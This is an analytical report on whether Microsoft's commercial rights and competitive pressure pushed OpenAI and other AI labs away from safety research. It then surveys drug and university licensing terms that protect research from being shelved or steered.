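In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

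*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

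OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources described three possible interpretations. The table shows how much computing power each would require, as a percentage of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The figures in the last row are one example that fits the source's description.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
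| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, reports that the team's actual share was between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. On the third reading of OpenAI's promise, 2% would have been enough for the first three years. OpenAI could therefore have given the team very little for most of the period without clearly breaking it, and it closed the team long before the fourth year.

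It is also unclear what the 1–2% is a percentage of. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, which is close to the second reading. If the hardware was old, the real contribution would be smaller. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI repeats the figure, according to Tokenfeed, but the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) came two months after the New Yorker article, so it may not be independent confirmation. The complaint names several OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, but not Microsoft. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had endangered the public, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

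Nobody in Kahn's account blames Microsoft for the refusals. As OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, Microsoft may have contributed to a general shortage of chips, but that doesn't explain why this team got so little. If OpenAI had 10% fewer chips than planned and cut every team equally, a team expecting 20 units of capacity would have received 18. The team would be cut to one or two units only if somebody decided that other work mattered more.

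Leike warned the board that OpenAI was putting its product and revenue first, and after resigning he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Microsoft received a share of the product revenue, but OpenAI also needed revenue to pay for its own research and keep up with competitors, so its executives might have made the same choice without a partner.

### The safety teams OpenAI closed

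Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose with each model. They described an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. In effect, they conceded that OpenAI would do a different kind of safety research, but denied that it cared less about safety.

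Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organization. This could improve safety if researchers who work alongside a model's developers find problems earlier. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that product work could crowd out long-term research when the same people do both. Having a separate team with its own budget protects against that to some extent, though the Superalignment team's budget evidently didn't protect it much.

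Many safety researchers left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had gone by August, including the co-founder John Schulman, besides Sutskever, Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. At the end of the year OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them.

We can't tell from departures and closed teams how much safety research OpenAI did in total. Suppose a lab has 40 safety researchers, half of them working on long-term problems. If 15 of the long-term researchers leave and the lab hires 20 people to test products, its safety staff grows from 40 to 45 while its long-term group shrinks from 20 to 5. The lab's claim that it expanded its safety work and its critics' claim that it cut long-term research would both be true.

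In May 2026, Rosie Campbell testified in court about the closure of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, where she had worked. The lawsuit was brought by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who later founded a competitor, xAI. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. She left because she saw no other role at OpenAI that would let her continue the work she wanted to do.

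This is first-hand evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show that Microsoft caused it. A lawyer cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood that developing AI required enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She replied that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Altman disagreed when he testified the following week. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money.

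If Altman is right, OpenAI without its investors might have done less safety research of every kind. The Superalignment team could hardly have expected a fifth of OpenAI's computing power if OpenAI had been able to afford little of it. As with the invented drug lab, the partner's money may have increased the total amount of safety research even if its share of the lab's work fell.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

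The clearest example of Microsoft bypassing a safety process is its 2022 test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who didn't know which model they were using. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a process in 2021 for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. The New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

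Campbell also testified that Microsoft had released the model before the board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't consider the model itself a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful."

Microsoft says in its account of its safety policies that the board's review process covered several models, including GPT-4. This is compatible with Campbell's testimony if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the general release. Semafor noted in February 2023 that Microsoft had not initially disclosed that it had tested its chatbot in India, or what it had learned from users there.

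Microsoft's commercial rights mattered here because it had both a copy of the model and a search engine, so it could reach the public without OpenAI's help. A drug company with an exclusive licence can also make decisions that the lab opposes, but it can't legally sell a drug until a regulator approves it. The joint board was a voluntary substitute for such a regulator, and in this case it evidently could not stop one of its two members.

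The incident doesn't show that OpenAI changed its research. It might have discouraged some safety work, since there is less point in evaluating a model carefully if the partner can release it before the evaluation is finished. But nobody in the published testimony describes a project that OpenAI dropped for this reason. The partnership also created the review process, and without it, OpenAI might not have had a comparable one in 2021.

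OpenAI's managers were also accused of bypassing reviews. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Altman also told directors that safety panels had approved features of GPT-4 when they had not, according to the New Yorker summary, and he didn't tell them that Microsoft had skipped the review in India. A lab whose chief executive wants to release products quickly may take shortcuts even if no partner is pressing it to.

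### Did Microsoft's help for Altman weaken safety research?

Microsoft may have affected OpenAI's research indirectly by supporting Altman after the board dismissed him in November 2023. California Insider reported from the trial that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had lawyers draw up paperwork for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff. He called the episode "amateur city" and said he feared a mass departure would be very bad for both companies.

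Microsoft's commercialization rights made its offer to OpenAI's staff more attractive. If Nadella was right that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue OpenAI's work, the staff could have kept developing the same models at the new company. Without those rights, they might have had to start again, and the board would have had less reason to fear losing them.

Altman's return seems to have made things harder for the Superalignment team. Sutskever had voted to dismiss him and never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its computing budget. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power worsened after the crisis. Campbell was concerned that the directors who joined afterwards had less safety experience than those they replaced.

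Microsoft's rights could plausibly have led to a weaker safety team, but several steps in that explanation are uncertain. Most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign, and Altman might have returned even if Microsoft had done nothing. Another of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Nadella also said he intervened to keep the staff together, a reason unrelated to safety research. An investor with a large shareholding but no licence would have wanted the same thing.

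The former directors' complaints mostly concerned Altman. Natasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss him, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on management keeping the board informed. Her concerns included Altman's resistance to oversight and what she called lies. In the reported testimony, she didn't accuse Microsoft of directing research.

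Musk's lawyers did criticize the terms of Microsoft's investment. Their expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, said OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly evaluating what it received. Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour, based his opinions on facts that the lawyers asked him to assume. Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, and Schizer replied that it could have had more. The exchange concerned the price of the rights and offers little evidence about whether they changed the research.

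The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The sworn testimony is still useful, although Musk owns a competitor and his lawyers selected several of the witnesses. The lawyers had a strong motive to find evidence that Microsoft had steered OpenAI away from safety, so it is somewhat informative that the testimony reported from the trial includes no instruction from Microsoft to cut safety research.

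### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

If partners' rights were the main reason for labs to neglect safety or basic research, labs with such partners should neglect them more than labs without. The most useful comparison is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), who collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half the credit.

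The table combines their counts of all generative AI papers with the commercial arrangements of four companies.

| Lab | Outside company with rights to its models | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and Microsoft help sell them; other rights mostly undisclosed | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | None, as Google owns it | 969 | 72 |
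| Meta | None | 64, probably an undercount | 196 |

Anthropic is the most obvious problem for the theory. It depends on large commercial partners, yet its safety papers, like OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, have far more citations than those of any university in the study. Amazon's and Google's rights evidently haven't prevented Anthropic from running a substantial safety programme, though it might have done even more without those rights.

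Anthropic's founders kept control of the company, which may have protected its research. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company's filing for its public offering played down both the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to speed up AI development, and that it wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A company selling shares has reason to sound like a normal business, so the filing is an imperfect guide to its research. Still, it suggests more pressure from competitors and future shareholders than from Amazon or Google.

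Google DeepMind appears to have moved in the direction critics feared, even though it has no outside partner. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published research fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep decline at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the lab may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and that it has changed from a pure research lab into one that also houses Google's Gemini product.

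Still, Google DeepMind is a poor test of what happens without commercial pressure, because Google owns everything the lab discovers and can decide what it studies. This gives Google more power than any partner in an alliance. DeepMind's history suggests that a lab can turn towards products without a licence holder, but it doesn't show that a commercial claim on the results is harmless.

Meta would be a better comparison if more were known about it, because it has its own products to promote but no outside company holds rights comparable to Microsoft's. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta itself chose to start allowing explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots, even after lawsuits accused Character.ai of harming teenagers with addictive bots. But their study did not collect papers from Meta's website, so it can't show whether Meta's basic research has narrowed.

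The pattern across the four companies therefore doesn't match their partners' rights very well. OpenAI, which had a partner, closed safety teams. Google DeepMind published less even though it had no partner, and Anthropic kept publishing influential safety research while it had several. Partners' rights are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of a general shift towards products, though they could still have had a smaller effect at OpenAI.

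### What publication counts can and can't measure

Companies in the study devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities, but the two groups focused on different problems. The companies concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. They paid little attention to bias or to harm that appears once people are using a product.

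4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion and legal liability, compared with 6% of the universities'. Neither group's papers on behavioural risks covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for part of this pattern, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms people. They also blame a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. Someone worried about superintelligent AI might welcome the same figures, because alignment is what the Superalignment team was supposed to research. So whether companies have moved "away from safety" depends partly on which kind of safety research one thinks is most important.

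The counts also have large gaps. The study seems to have missed an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's citation total by nearly three quarters. It included research blog posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but left out their system cards, the reports that describe tests of each new model. An AI model sorted the papers into categories, based mostly on their titles and abstracts.

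OpenAI's 64 papers come to about 12 a year. A lab with a steady research programme could easily publish 8 papers one year and 16 the next, and only a fraction of those would concern safety. A moderate change after a new contract would therefore be almost impossible to distinguish from chance.

Even an accurate count of papers would miss research that a company keeps secret. If Google DeepMind publishes half as many papers, it may be doing half as much research, or it may be doing the same amount and sharing less of it with competitors. Doing less research would mean a loss of knowledge, while sharing less would hurt outside researchers without showing that the lab's own priorities had changed. Paper counts also don't measure how much computing power a project used, which was the subject of the Superalignment team's main complaint.

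More recent figures don't solve these problems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analysed 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, but it grouped them by conference and year, not by the authors' employers. In its data, the number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,898 to 5,286. A lab that presented the same number each year would have seen its share fall by almost two thirds without doing any less research.

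Spending on computing power is a better measure of priorities, but the available figures are too broad to isolate safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that serving customers hadn't crowded out research in general, but the 73% combines safety research with work on more capable models. Gan's model starts from the assumption that a lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, which is not a measured figure.

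It is hard to tell whether these rights have moved labs away from safety research, partly because the same experiment can improve both safety and performance. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but has a harder time telling safety research from capabilities research. Even a provider that wanted to cut a lab's safety experiments would therefore have trouble identifying them.

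### How strong the main claims are

In the table, "shown" means several consistent accounts support a claim and no public evidence seriously contradicts it. "Plausible" means the claim has a credible mechanism and some evidence, but other explanations fit about as well. "Unsupported" means there is little or no public evidence for the claim, though it could still be true.

| Claim | Grade | What could change the grade |
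|---|---|---|
| Superalignment received far less than 20% of OpenAI's computing power | Shown | OpenAI's quarterly allocation records |
| Microsoft's rights caused that shortfall | Unsupported | Evidence that executives refused requests because of Microsoft's demands or expected reaction |
| OpenAI reduced its separate long-term safety teams | Shown | Evidence that the same work continued at a similar scale elsewhere in the company |
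| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before the joint board approved it | Shown | A dated approval from the board |
| Microsoft's support for Altman weakened safety research | Plausible | Computing allocations before and after November 2023 |
| Labs favour saleable research to please partners, without instructions | Plausible | Comparisons with similar labs that granted no rights |
| Partners' rights are the main reason AI labs have turned towards products | Unsupported | A consistently larger shift at labs with such partners |

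### A study that could separate rights from competition

Four large labs are too few to settle the question. Even if partners' rights had no effect, OpenAI would have a one-in-four chance of having the largest fall in long-term safety research by luck. A convincing study would need dozens of AI developers, most of them much smaller than these four.

Suppose researchers recruited 40 developers, half of which had given a cloud company rights to sell or build on their models and half of which had raised similar sums by selling shares alone. Each developer would supply monthly records of its projects, including staff time and computing power, for the two years before its deal and the two years after. Reviewers who didn't know which developers had partners would sort the projects into long-term safety, safety testing for current products, other basic research and product development.

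If long-term safety's share of computing power fell from 10% to 6% at developers with partners and from 10% to 8% at the others, competition and the need for revenue could explain two percentage points of the larger fall. The other two points would be a reasonable first estimate of the partner's effect. The researchers would also have to check that both groups followed similar trends before the deals, because a lab that already plans to concentrate on products may be more willing to license them.

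That comparison still wouldn't separate the effects of the right to sell from those of depending on the partner's computing power. To separate them, the study should include developers that buy most of their capacity from one cloud company without giving it any rights to their models. If their safety research falls just as much, the supply contract probably matters more than the licence. The study should record the total amount of safety research as well as its share, because the share could fall while the total grows if the partner's money pays for more research of every kind.

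OpenAI could provide a further test because Microsoft gave up some of its rights in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. If those rights had been holding back long-term research at OpenAI, that research should have recovered after these dates compared with similar research at other labs. A recovery would be hard to interpret because OpenAI was also raising far more money and gaining access to other suppliers. Finding no recovery would be more informative, particularly if OpenAI's records showed that it had spare computing power.

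## Which terms have protected research in drug and university agreements?

The terms with the best evidence behind them require a partner to develop a project or give it back. Even for these, there is more evidence about how often contracts include them than about how many projects they saved. The case for terms that limit a partner's steering of research or protect basic research rests mostly on economic reasoning and a few histories. Most protections also require the lab to give something up, usually by accepting a lower price.

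### Duties to develop the project

The usual protection against shelving is a diligence obligation. In *Who's on First?*, Edwards analysed drug licences signed since 2007 and found 627 with such obligations. Of all the obligations he counted, 45% required "commercially reasonable" or diligent efforts, 27% set a development timetable, 17% required minimum payments after launch, and the rest required minimum spending. More than half of the licences with an efforts obligation had no other type of diligence obligation. The law firm Morgan Lewis similarly describes efforts obligations as customary in alliances and timetables as occasional.

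The meaning of "commercially reasonable" depends on whose behaviour sets the standard. Quinn Emanuel's *Life Sciences Update* (2026) distinguishes inward-facing definitions, which compare the partner's effort with its usual practice, from outward-facing ones, which compare it with that of similar companies. A partner that routinely neglects small projects can neglect another and still meet an inward-facing standard. Under an outward-facing standard, its usual practice doesn't excuse the neglect, as Alexion discovered, but the lab has to prove what a typical company would have done.

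Even a lab that proves its case may find that the duty did little to deter the partner. In the Auris and Alexion cases, the Delaware court multiplied each lost milestone payment by the estimated chance that it would have come due. Under the invented lab's contract, a partner that wrongly dropped the antibody before Phase I would owe about $35 million for the trial and approval milestones, before discounting, which is the same amount it could have expected to pay if it had continued. By stopping, it would still avoid the cost of the trials and any harm to a competing drug of its own.

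Specific duties are easier to check. In a Stanford University licence that appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Diligence Clause in Contracts*, the company had to sequence a stated amount of DNA, make a stated number of compounds and apply to start human trials, all by fixed dates. If it missed a date despite reasonable efforts, the two sides had to negotiate. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Diligence obligations in partnering agreements* suggests a stricter version, in which the licensee must meet its milestones to keep the rights. If it doesn't, the lab can recover the project without proving how much money it lost.

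Universities ask for deadlines more often than other licensors do. According to the law firm Freshfields, licensees often resist because deadlines reduce their flexibility, and they argue that a large upfront payment already gives them reason to work hard. A lab that insists on deadlines will therefore probably get a lower upfront offer.

A partner can also meet a deadline with little progress, for example by starting a small, cheap trial. A minimum budget would make this harder, but only 40 of the licences Edwards examined required any level of development spending. Partners' lawyers also try to narrow the duty to make development efforts. In *Efforts obligations*, Abrol suggests that licensees consider whether this duty should begin only once the lab has handed over its know-how, or once current studies have succeeded. Under the second condition, a partner that never finished those studies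 might never owe any effort.

Figures from company acquisitions suggest that efforts duties matter. Portolano Cavallo's *Diligent requirements for life sciences deals and earn-outs* reports a 2015 study by SRS Acquiom. Of 17 deals with weaker duties, such as a promise not to act in bad faith, only three had produced a milestone payment, compared with 48% of all the deals. If the true rate for the 17 had also been 48%, the chance of seeing so few would have been about one in a hundred. But sellers with better drugs may have been able to demand stronger duties, so the duties may not explain the whole difference.

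### Fees that make an idle licence expensive

Universities often charge a licensee for every year it keeps a licence. *Shirking, sharing risk and shelving* (Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby, 2009) reports a survey of 62 American university licensing offices, of which 89% usually included annual payments in their contracts and 72% usually included milestone payments. Most of these inventions risk being shelved because at least three quarters are no more than laboratory prototypes when a company licenses them.

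Some companies license an invention to keep it from competitors, while others intend to develop it and later change their minds. Becton Dickinson, for example, licensed an antibody from Johns Hopkins University and spent money on it, then decided to leave the therapeutics business. In 1997 another company, CellPro, asked the US government to take the licence back. The Bayh–Dole Act, which lets universities own inventions from federally funded research, allows this if nobody is making reasonable efforts to commercialize the invention. The government had never used this power when Dechenaux and colleagues wrote, so universities had to rely on their contracts.

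An annual fee gives a company that has lost interest in an invention a reason to return its licence. Suppose an invention has passed its technical tests and would earn $50 million on the market. A committed licensee would spend $10 million to be sure of launching it. A licensee that now prefers another project would spend nothing, but the invention would still have a 10% chance of reaching the market. The idle licence is therefore worth $5 million to that company, so a $6 million fee would make it return the licence. The committed licensee would still make $34 million after paying the fee.

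The annual fee lowers what a company will pay overall. Suppose the technical tests cost $5 million and have a 50% chance of success, and the company thinks it is 80% likely to stay committed. Without the fee, the university could collect $11.5 million on average. With it, the average falls to $11 million, because the company might have to return a licence that was still worth something to it. The university gives up $500,000 for a 10% chance of getting back an invention that works. If the company were less than about 29% likely to stay committed, it would refuse the deal even with no upfront payment.

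The annual fee does not deter a company that wants to block the invention. Such a company can skip the technical work, so the later payments never fall due. A large upfront fee may deter it. In the example, a company certain to stay committed would pay up to $15 million upfront. Suppose the blocking company would lose $30 million if a rival launched the invention, and there is a 40% chance of that if it turns the licence down. It would pay at most $12 million for the licence (40% of $30 million), so a price of $15 million excludes it.

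However, a company that would lose $45 million from a rival's launch would pay up to $18 million for the licence and outbid the genuine developer. Dechenaux and colleagues show that in such cases the university may do best to charge nothing upfront and ask for large payments on technical success. If the tests fail, the university takes the licence back and offers it to a second company, which may believe that the first never really tried. For this to work, the university must give up its guaranteed money and the second company must be willing to invest in an apparent failure.

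These results describe what universities should do if companies behave as the model assumes. The survey evidence is more mixed. 19% of the offices volunteered that they used annual payments to enforce diligence, but another 18% said companies had shelved inventions despite the offices' best efforts. Offices do seem willing to terminate licences over breaches, since 78% gave missed payments or unmet diligence duties as the reason for their past terminations.

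Milestone payments may also pull scientists away from basic research. Universities share licence income with the inventor, who received 40% on average in the survey. In the model, milestones reward inventors for helping with development when they would prefer to do research. A parallel survey of 112 companies found that milestones were by far the most important payment term when the companies needed the inventor's help. Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby (2011) add in *Inventor Moral Hazard in University Licensing* that companies can monitor inventors' effort better by hiring them as consultants, which raises the upfront fee a university can charge. A university that wants to protect both the invention and the inventor's other research therefore has to give up some of the inventor's help with development or some licence income.

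### Taking a stalled project back

Reversion gives the lab another chance to develop the drug if the partner leaves, but the patents alone may not be worth much. The lab also needs the trial data, the remaining drug supplies and people who know how to make the drug. If the contract doesn't require the partner to provide these, the lab may have to repeat years of work.

Reversion costs the partner money because it weakens the partner's control over the lab. In the earlier example about side research, letting the lab keep its patents after termination cost the partner $3 million. A partner that agrees to reversion will probably try to recover some of the cost elsewhere in the contract.

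The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, uses a version designed for funders. The foundation says that drug companies were reluctant to work on the disease in the late 1990s and that no breakthrough treatment for its underlying cause was in development. It therefore began paying companies to do the research, an approach called venture philanthropy. In 2000 it signed one of the first such deals, with Aurora Biosciences. The foundation's lawyer, Ken Schaner, couldn't sleep that night because he worried that Aurora might lose interest and shelve the project, according to Scientific American's *Disease Charities Bargain for New Drug Profits*.

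His solution was the interruption licence. As Schaner & Lubitz's *The Importance of An Interruption License* (2009) explains, the company grants the charity an exclusive licence to whatever the company invents with the award. The licence exists from the first day but stays dormant unless the company stops making reasonable efforts for an extended period. The charity can then continue the work, usually with another company. Here the charity is the partner and the company is the lab, so the clause protects the project if the lab loses interest or money.

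One charity used the clause in late 2008. A company had taken a drug into Phase III but could not afford to finish, and it had failed to find a licensee. When the news spread, other companies approached the charity. It chose a well-funded start-up, two of whose officers had worked for the original developer. The contract didn't require the charity to pay the developer anything, but the charity offered a share of any royalties in exchange for help with the transfer, because it needed the cooperation of the people who understood the drug, many of whom were about to lose their jobs. The charity also agreed to put more money into the trials.

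Schaner & Lubitz, who sell advice on these clauses, argue that the company would probably have shelved the drug otherwise. They concede that it might eventually have found a buyer, but the charity's reputation and its search for a new developer seem to have helped. The account names neither the charity nor the drug, but it may describe an enzyme from Altus Pharmaceuticals, in which the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had invested about $25 million. Scientific American reports that the foundation's interruption rights proved useful there too.

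That company admitted it had stopped. A company that only slows down will probably dispute a claim that it has interrupted the work, and the charity may struggle to prove it. Schaner & Lubitz still expected such a claim to be useful because it might push the company to resume, which they thought was better than a transfer.

The foundation's most famous success doesn't test the clause, because Vertex, which later bought Aurora, received $150 million from the foundation and kept working on the drug that became Kalydeco. The foundation sold its royalties for $3.3 billion, according to Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion*. The clause could make it harder for a weaker company to raise money, since other investors would know that the foundation might take the project just when the company was in trouble.

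### Limits on what the partner can claim

Limiting a partner's license to a narrow field of use reduces its influence over a lab's research because the lab can still benefit from unexpected findings outside that field. If a lab licenses an antibody only for inflammatory disease, it keeps the rights to any use in nerve disease, so the research director has more reason to let a scientist follow up an unexpected result there.

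Licences often limit the field of use. In the 617 licences where Edwards could classify the field, 24% limited it by disease, 21% by type of product and 13% by both. The remaining 42% allowed all uses, which was most common when the seller was a university or a biotechnology firm. The largest drug companies limited the field by disease more often when they were selling. They may have had more bargaining power or their own plans for the other diseases.

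Limiting a partner's rights to one disease can fail when the same molecule also treats another. If another company sold the antibody more cheaply for nerve disease, some doctors might prescribe it for inflammation, so the partner has good reason to demand rights to the molecule for all diseases. Narrower rights are also worth less. Edwards lists scope among four features that generally determine how the two firms divide an alliance's value.

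A lab can also limit how many projects the partner has under option, but the limit has to be tight. Suppose a lab has ten projects, each with a 30% chance of passing Phase II, and the partner may license any three after seeing the results. On average three will pass, and the chance of more than three passing is only about one in three. The option therefore covers nearly everything of value, and the lab's incentives are almost the same as with no limit. The lab would have more freedom if the partner had to name its three projects at signature, but the partner would then pay less because it would be choosing before knowing which ones work.

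An expiry date stops the partner from waiting indefinitely, which is why NIH advised universities to keep options short. The option period should run from a specified event, such as delivery of the Phase I report. If it runs from delivery of "complete" data, the partner can keep asking for another experiment. A short option can also hurt the lab, because a cautious partner may decline a drug it would have licensed with six more months of data, and other companies may then wonder what was wrong with it. BioSci, a company that analyses drug deals, found that the length of the option is often blacked out in published contracts, which makes it hard for outsiders to study which periods work best.

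Freedom to work with others helps a lab pay for research its partner doesn't want. ALZA and Galapagos lacked this freedom and needed a partner's consent for deals that could have funded or added projects. A reasonable compromise is to bar the lab from working with competitors on the licensed drug but leave everything else open. The partner may still worry that its know-how will reach a competitor, and will probably want either tighter confidentiality rules or a lower price.

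### Who breaks a tie

Many alliances have a joint steering committee, which settles questions the contract left open. *Mechanisms of Hybrid Governance* (Reuer and Devarakonda, 2013) found that firms were more likely to set one up when they expected to need to adapt their plans together. *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations* (Devarakonda and Reuer) found that these committees also help the firms share knowledge within the scope of the alliance.

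These committees usually decide by consensus, so the partner can't outvote the lab, but either side can block a decision. Delay tends to hurt the lab more. If the two firms in the invented alliance argue for six months about the Phase I dose, the partner loses some time, while the lab waits that long for an $8 million payment it may need for salaries.

Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid administrative interfaces*, studied how drug alliances handle this problem. Firms were more likely to delegate decisions to a committee when they had to coordinate closely. They were more likely to let one firm take over a disputed decision when a stalemate would be especially costly. Hanisch and colleagues call this authority reversion. It is different from the reversion of rights, which returns a drug to the lab.

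Contracts typically require negotiation before one party can decide a dispute alone. Under a sample clause from Law Insider, a collection of contract terms, a dispute goes first to senior executives, who must negotiate in good faith. If they cannot agree, the licensee decides operational matters that concern only the licensed products in its territory.

The limits on the partner's final say protect the lab's other research. Without them, the hypothetical partner could use its casting vote on the antibody to move scientists from the cancer programme. An agreement with the biotechnology firm Xencor, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts*, bars the steering committee from amending the contract. Alnylam's agreement with MedCo, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Decision Making Clause in Contracts*, excludes some disputes from MedCo's final authority.

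A right to leave may also restrain whoever has the final say. *The optimal allocation of decision and exit rights in organizations* models contracts that assign both rights, and finds that such contracts can lead to the most efficient decision even though exit destroys some of the project's value. A small lab may benefit little from a right to leave, because it often can't afford to continue alone.

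Hanisch and colleagues explain when firms choose these arrangements but don't establish that limited voting rights preserve a lab's side research. At ALZA, formal votes mattered less than one might expect. Keeping control also costs money, as Repligen's lower royalty shows. Haeussler and Higgins add that whoever holds a control right is obliged to decide in the partnership's interest. A lab that has never run a large trial may therefore do better to give up control over such trials and use its bargaining power to keep its own research budget.

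### Publication rights and unrestricted money

A lab can rarely promise its scientists immediate publication, because in many countries publishing before filing for a patent would lose them the right to one. It can instead set a short, fixed delay. For example, a contract might give the partner 30 days to read a manuscript and another 60 days to file a patent application if it finds an invention. After those 90 days, the scientists could publish even if the partner wasn't ready.

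This works only if the partner can't restart the review period by requesting changes. The partner also shouldn't be able to remove a result by calling it confidential, though it can fairly ask the lab to leave out secrets the partner supplied. These terms let competitors learn about the work sooner, so the partner may pay less. The lab may recover some of that money through lower salaries, since scientists seem willing to accept less pay for more scientific freedom.

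Publication rights are common enough to be a realistic option, since most partners in Lerner and Merges's sample had no power to delay publications. But they protect findings that already exist. They help basic research only indirectly, by making it more rewarding for scientists, and the lab can still refuse to fund the next study.

Unrestricted funds let a lab pay for research its partner didn't choose. The best evidence for their effect comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's flexible funding, which seems to have encouraged scientists to take more risks. But those scientists had no drug company waiting to license a product, so a lab in an alliance might respond less strongly.

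Partners sometimes agree to fund open-ended research. Almost two thirds of the annual money in Sandoz's revised agreement with Scripps was for general purposes. The lab could still cancel the benefit by cutting its own spending. If the invented partner provides $1 million a year for open-ended research and the lab moves $1 million of its own money from such research to the antibody, open-ended research gets no more money than before. To prevent this, the contract would need to set a minimum for the lab's total spending on open-ended work. This would leave the lab less flexibility in a bad year, and the partner would probably take the $1 million out of the $6 million it pays for the antibody.

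### How the terms compare

Any of these protections can be lost in a renegotiation. Edwards, in *Changing the Deal*, counted about 300 amendments to drug alliances a year in filings with the US securities regulator. A lab that needs cash may sell back a right it fought for in the original agreement, so a protection is worth more to a lab with cash reserves.

In the table, "moderate" means outcomes in real cases or comparisons support the term. "Weak" means support comes mainly from theory, how often contracts use the term, or what happened without it.

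| Term | Pressure it answers | Likely cost to the lab | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially reasonable efforts | Shelving | Small, since partners routinely accept it | Moderate: courts have enforced it, though years later |
| Dated duties | Shelving | Lower upfront payment | Weak: easy to check, but a partner can meet them cheaply |
| Annual fees | Shelving after a change of mind | Slightly lower total payments | Weak: a model and mixed survey answers |
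| Reversion or interruption licence | Shelving | Lower price, or a share of later royalties | Moderate: at least one transfer of a Phase III drug |
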